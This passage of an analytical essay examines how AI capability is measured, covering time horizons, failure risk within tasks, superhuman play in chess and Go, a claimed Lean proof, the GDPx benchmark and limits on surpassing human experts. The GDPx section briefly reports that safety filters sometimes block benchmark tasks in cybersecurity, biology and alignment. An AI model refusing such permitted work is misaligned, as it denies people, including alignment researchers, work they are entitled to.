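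Developers have begun to report stricter measures of reliability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of questions on a financial-analysis benchmark correctly in all five attempts. That would require a 91 percent success rate per attempt if every question were equally hard, but only 62.5 percent if the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong. In the second case, a user who knew which questions the model always got right could rely on it for those.

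### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

Ord's revision implies that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In November 2026, Zhao showed that time-horizon curves can't establish this, because they combine tasks of different difficulty.

Suppose an agent's hourly risk of failure is constant within each task, and it completes half of hard tasks that take one hour and half of easy tasks that take 16 hours. If half the tasks of each length are hard, it completes 73 percent of one-hour tasks, 45 percent of four-hour tasks and 25 percent of 16-hour tasks. From these averages, the hourly risk seems to fall by about two-thirds after the fourth hour, though it stays constant within each task. The apparent fall occurs because the agent fails almost all the long, hard tasks, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

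Repeated runs of the same task provide a better test. In this example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 36 percent of four-hour tasks, which is also its success rate for one run of an eight-hour task. These rates match when the failure rate is constant, because two four-hour runs carry the same total risk as one eight-hour run. The risk rises during a task if double successes on four-hour tasks are more common than single successes on eight-hour tasks, and falls if they are rarer.

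Zhao applied this test to tens of thousands of METR's runs and found no clear evidence of falling risk. In METR's older data, all five leading models showed a rising risk. In the newer data, nine of ten did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty, which can't be confirmed from the data. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, though Zhao checked the proofs and results.

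A rising risk could mean that mistakes accumulate, or that tasks get harder faster than they get longer, as they might if they contain a few very hard steps. Evaluators would need to test the same task at several lengths to find out. Until they do, nobody knows whether agents get better or worse at staying on course, which matters a great deal for a project lasting years.

### Fields where AI has passed the best humans

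Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. In both games programs then went well past the best humans, so human ability is not a natural ceiling for AI. The time programs took to move through the range of human ability varied widely. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, estimated that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman at chess and about 30 years at Go. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, going from the level of an untrained person to a trained one took about three years.

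Hilton's model gives a rough way to compare chess with the time horizon. In the model, one doubling of ability gives a player two-to-one odds against its former self, or about 120 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Fifteen doublings are therefore about 1,800 points, the distance from a decent club player to the strongest engines, rated around 3,600. Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest human rating so far, was 2,882. The engines are about six doublings above him, although human and engine ratings come from separate lists and aren't strictly comparable.

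If the time horizon worked like chess ability, 15 doublings would take AI from well below the best experts to well above them. This is the strongest argument for premise 4. It depends on Hilton's account of why long tasks are hard, and it applies most naturally to fields like chess, where a program can check immediately whether an attempt succeeded.

Mathematics is the most important field of that kind. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, but some teenage contestants scored higher. On 21 November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentioned a claimed proof, produced with Claude and written in Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz had not yet examined the claim.

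Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. If it accepts a proof, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the proof adds no hidden assumptions. That is far less work than checking a long argument line by line. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it would be strong evidence that AI can help produce better mathematics than the best humans had managed alone, though how much people contributed would also matter.

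A correct proof would meet the standard for better work in only one field. AI could be far beyond every mathematician for several years and still do worse than people at most office jobs. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, says GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", but the same model struggles to work out what its users want. The differences can be extreme outside software. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

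### Twelve percent on GDPx

A benchmark published in November 2026 suggests that AI is still far from meeting the standard for breadth. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software engineering. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 percent, and almost every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, while GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and in tasks related to AI self-improvement.

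Safety filters lower the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by sometimes blocking tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those three fields. The filters can't explain the zeros in finance and law, where they don't normally apply.

The benchmark's makers also wanted it to be hard. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, built it with 14 specialised data companies and discusses what it takes to write tasks that models solve less than 20 percent of the time. Companies that sell training tasks to AI developers would benefit from showing what models still can't do. A score of 12 percent therefore shows that difficult work remains, but not how far models are behind people. Measuring that gap would require leading experts to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. The models would be close to the experts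 if the experts scored 15 percent, but far behind if they scored 90 percent.

### Where there is little room above the best humans

In some fields, even unlimited ability would gain little over the best human experts. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. Draughts is harder, but Marion Tinsley, its greatest player, lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

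Chance sets a similar limit on forecasting. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with true probability *p* and a forecast of *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Suppose a type of event happens 70 percent of the time, and nobody can predict individual cases any better than that. A perfect forecaster who always says 70 percent scores 0.21, while an expert who says 60 percent scores 0.22. The expert is within 5 percent of the best possible score, and even a thousandfold increase in ability couldn't bring the score below 0.21.

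But a forecaster with better information may not face the same limit. If an AI reads shipping records that no human analyst has time for, an event that looks 70 percent likely to people may look 95 percent likely to the AI. The gain can still be modest in systems where small errors grow quickly. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20.

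Slow feedback is a different kind of limit. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and learned from every result. In much expert work, results don't come that quickly.

Suppose a manager's large decisions take two years to show results. Telling a 60 percent success rate from a 50 percent one takes about 100 decisions, so a manager who makes five a year needs two decades. A thousand copies of an AI could make 100 decisions in a day, but they would still have to wait two years for the results, so they could complete only two rounds of learning in five years.

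An AI learning to manage companies might avoid some of the wait for results by studying past decisions, although records rarely show what would have happened if the manager had chosen differently. Human experts also learn from slow feedback, and an AI that pooled results from a thousand companies could see more outcomes in its first two years than any manager sees in a career. It could therefore surpass the best managers after one or two rounds of feedback, but it couldn't keep improving every four months if each improvement depended on results that take two years to arrive.
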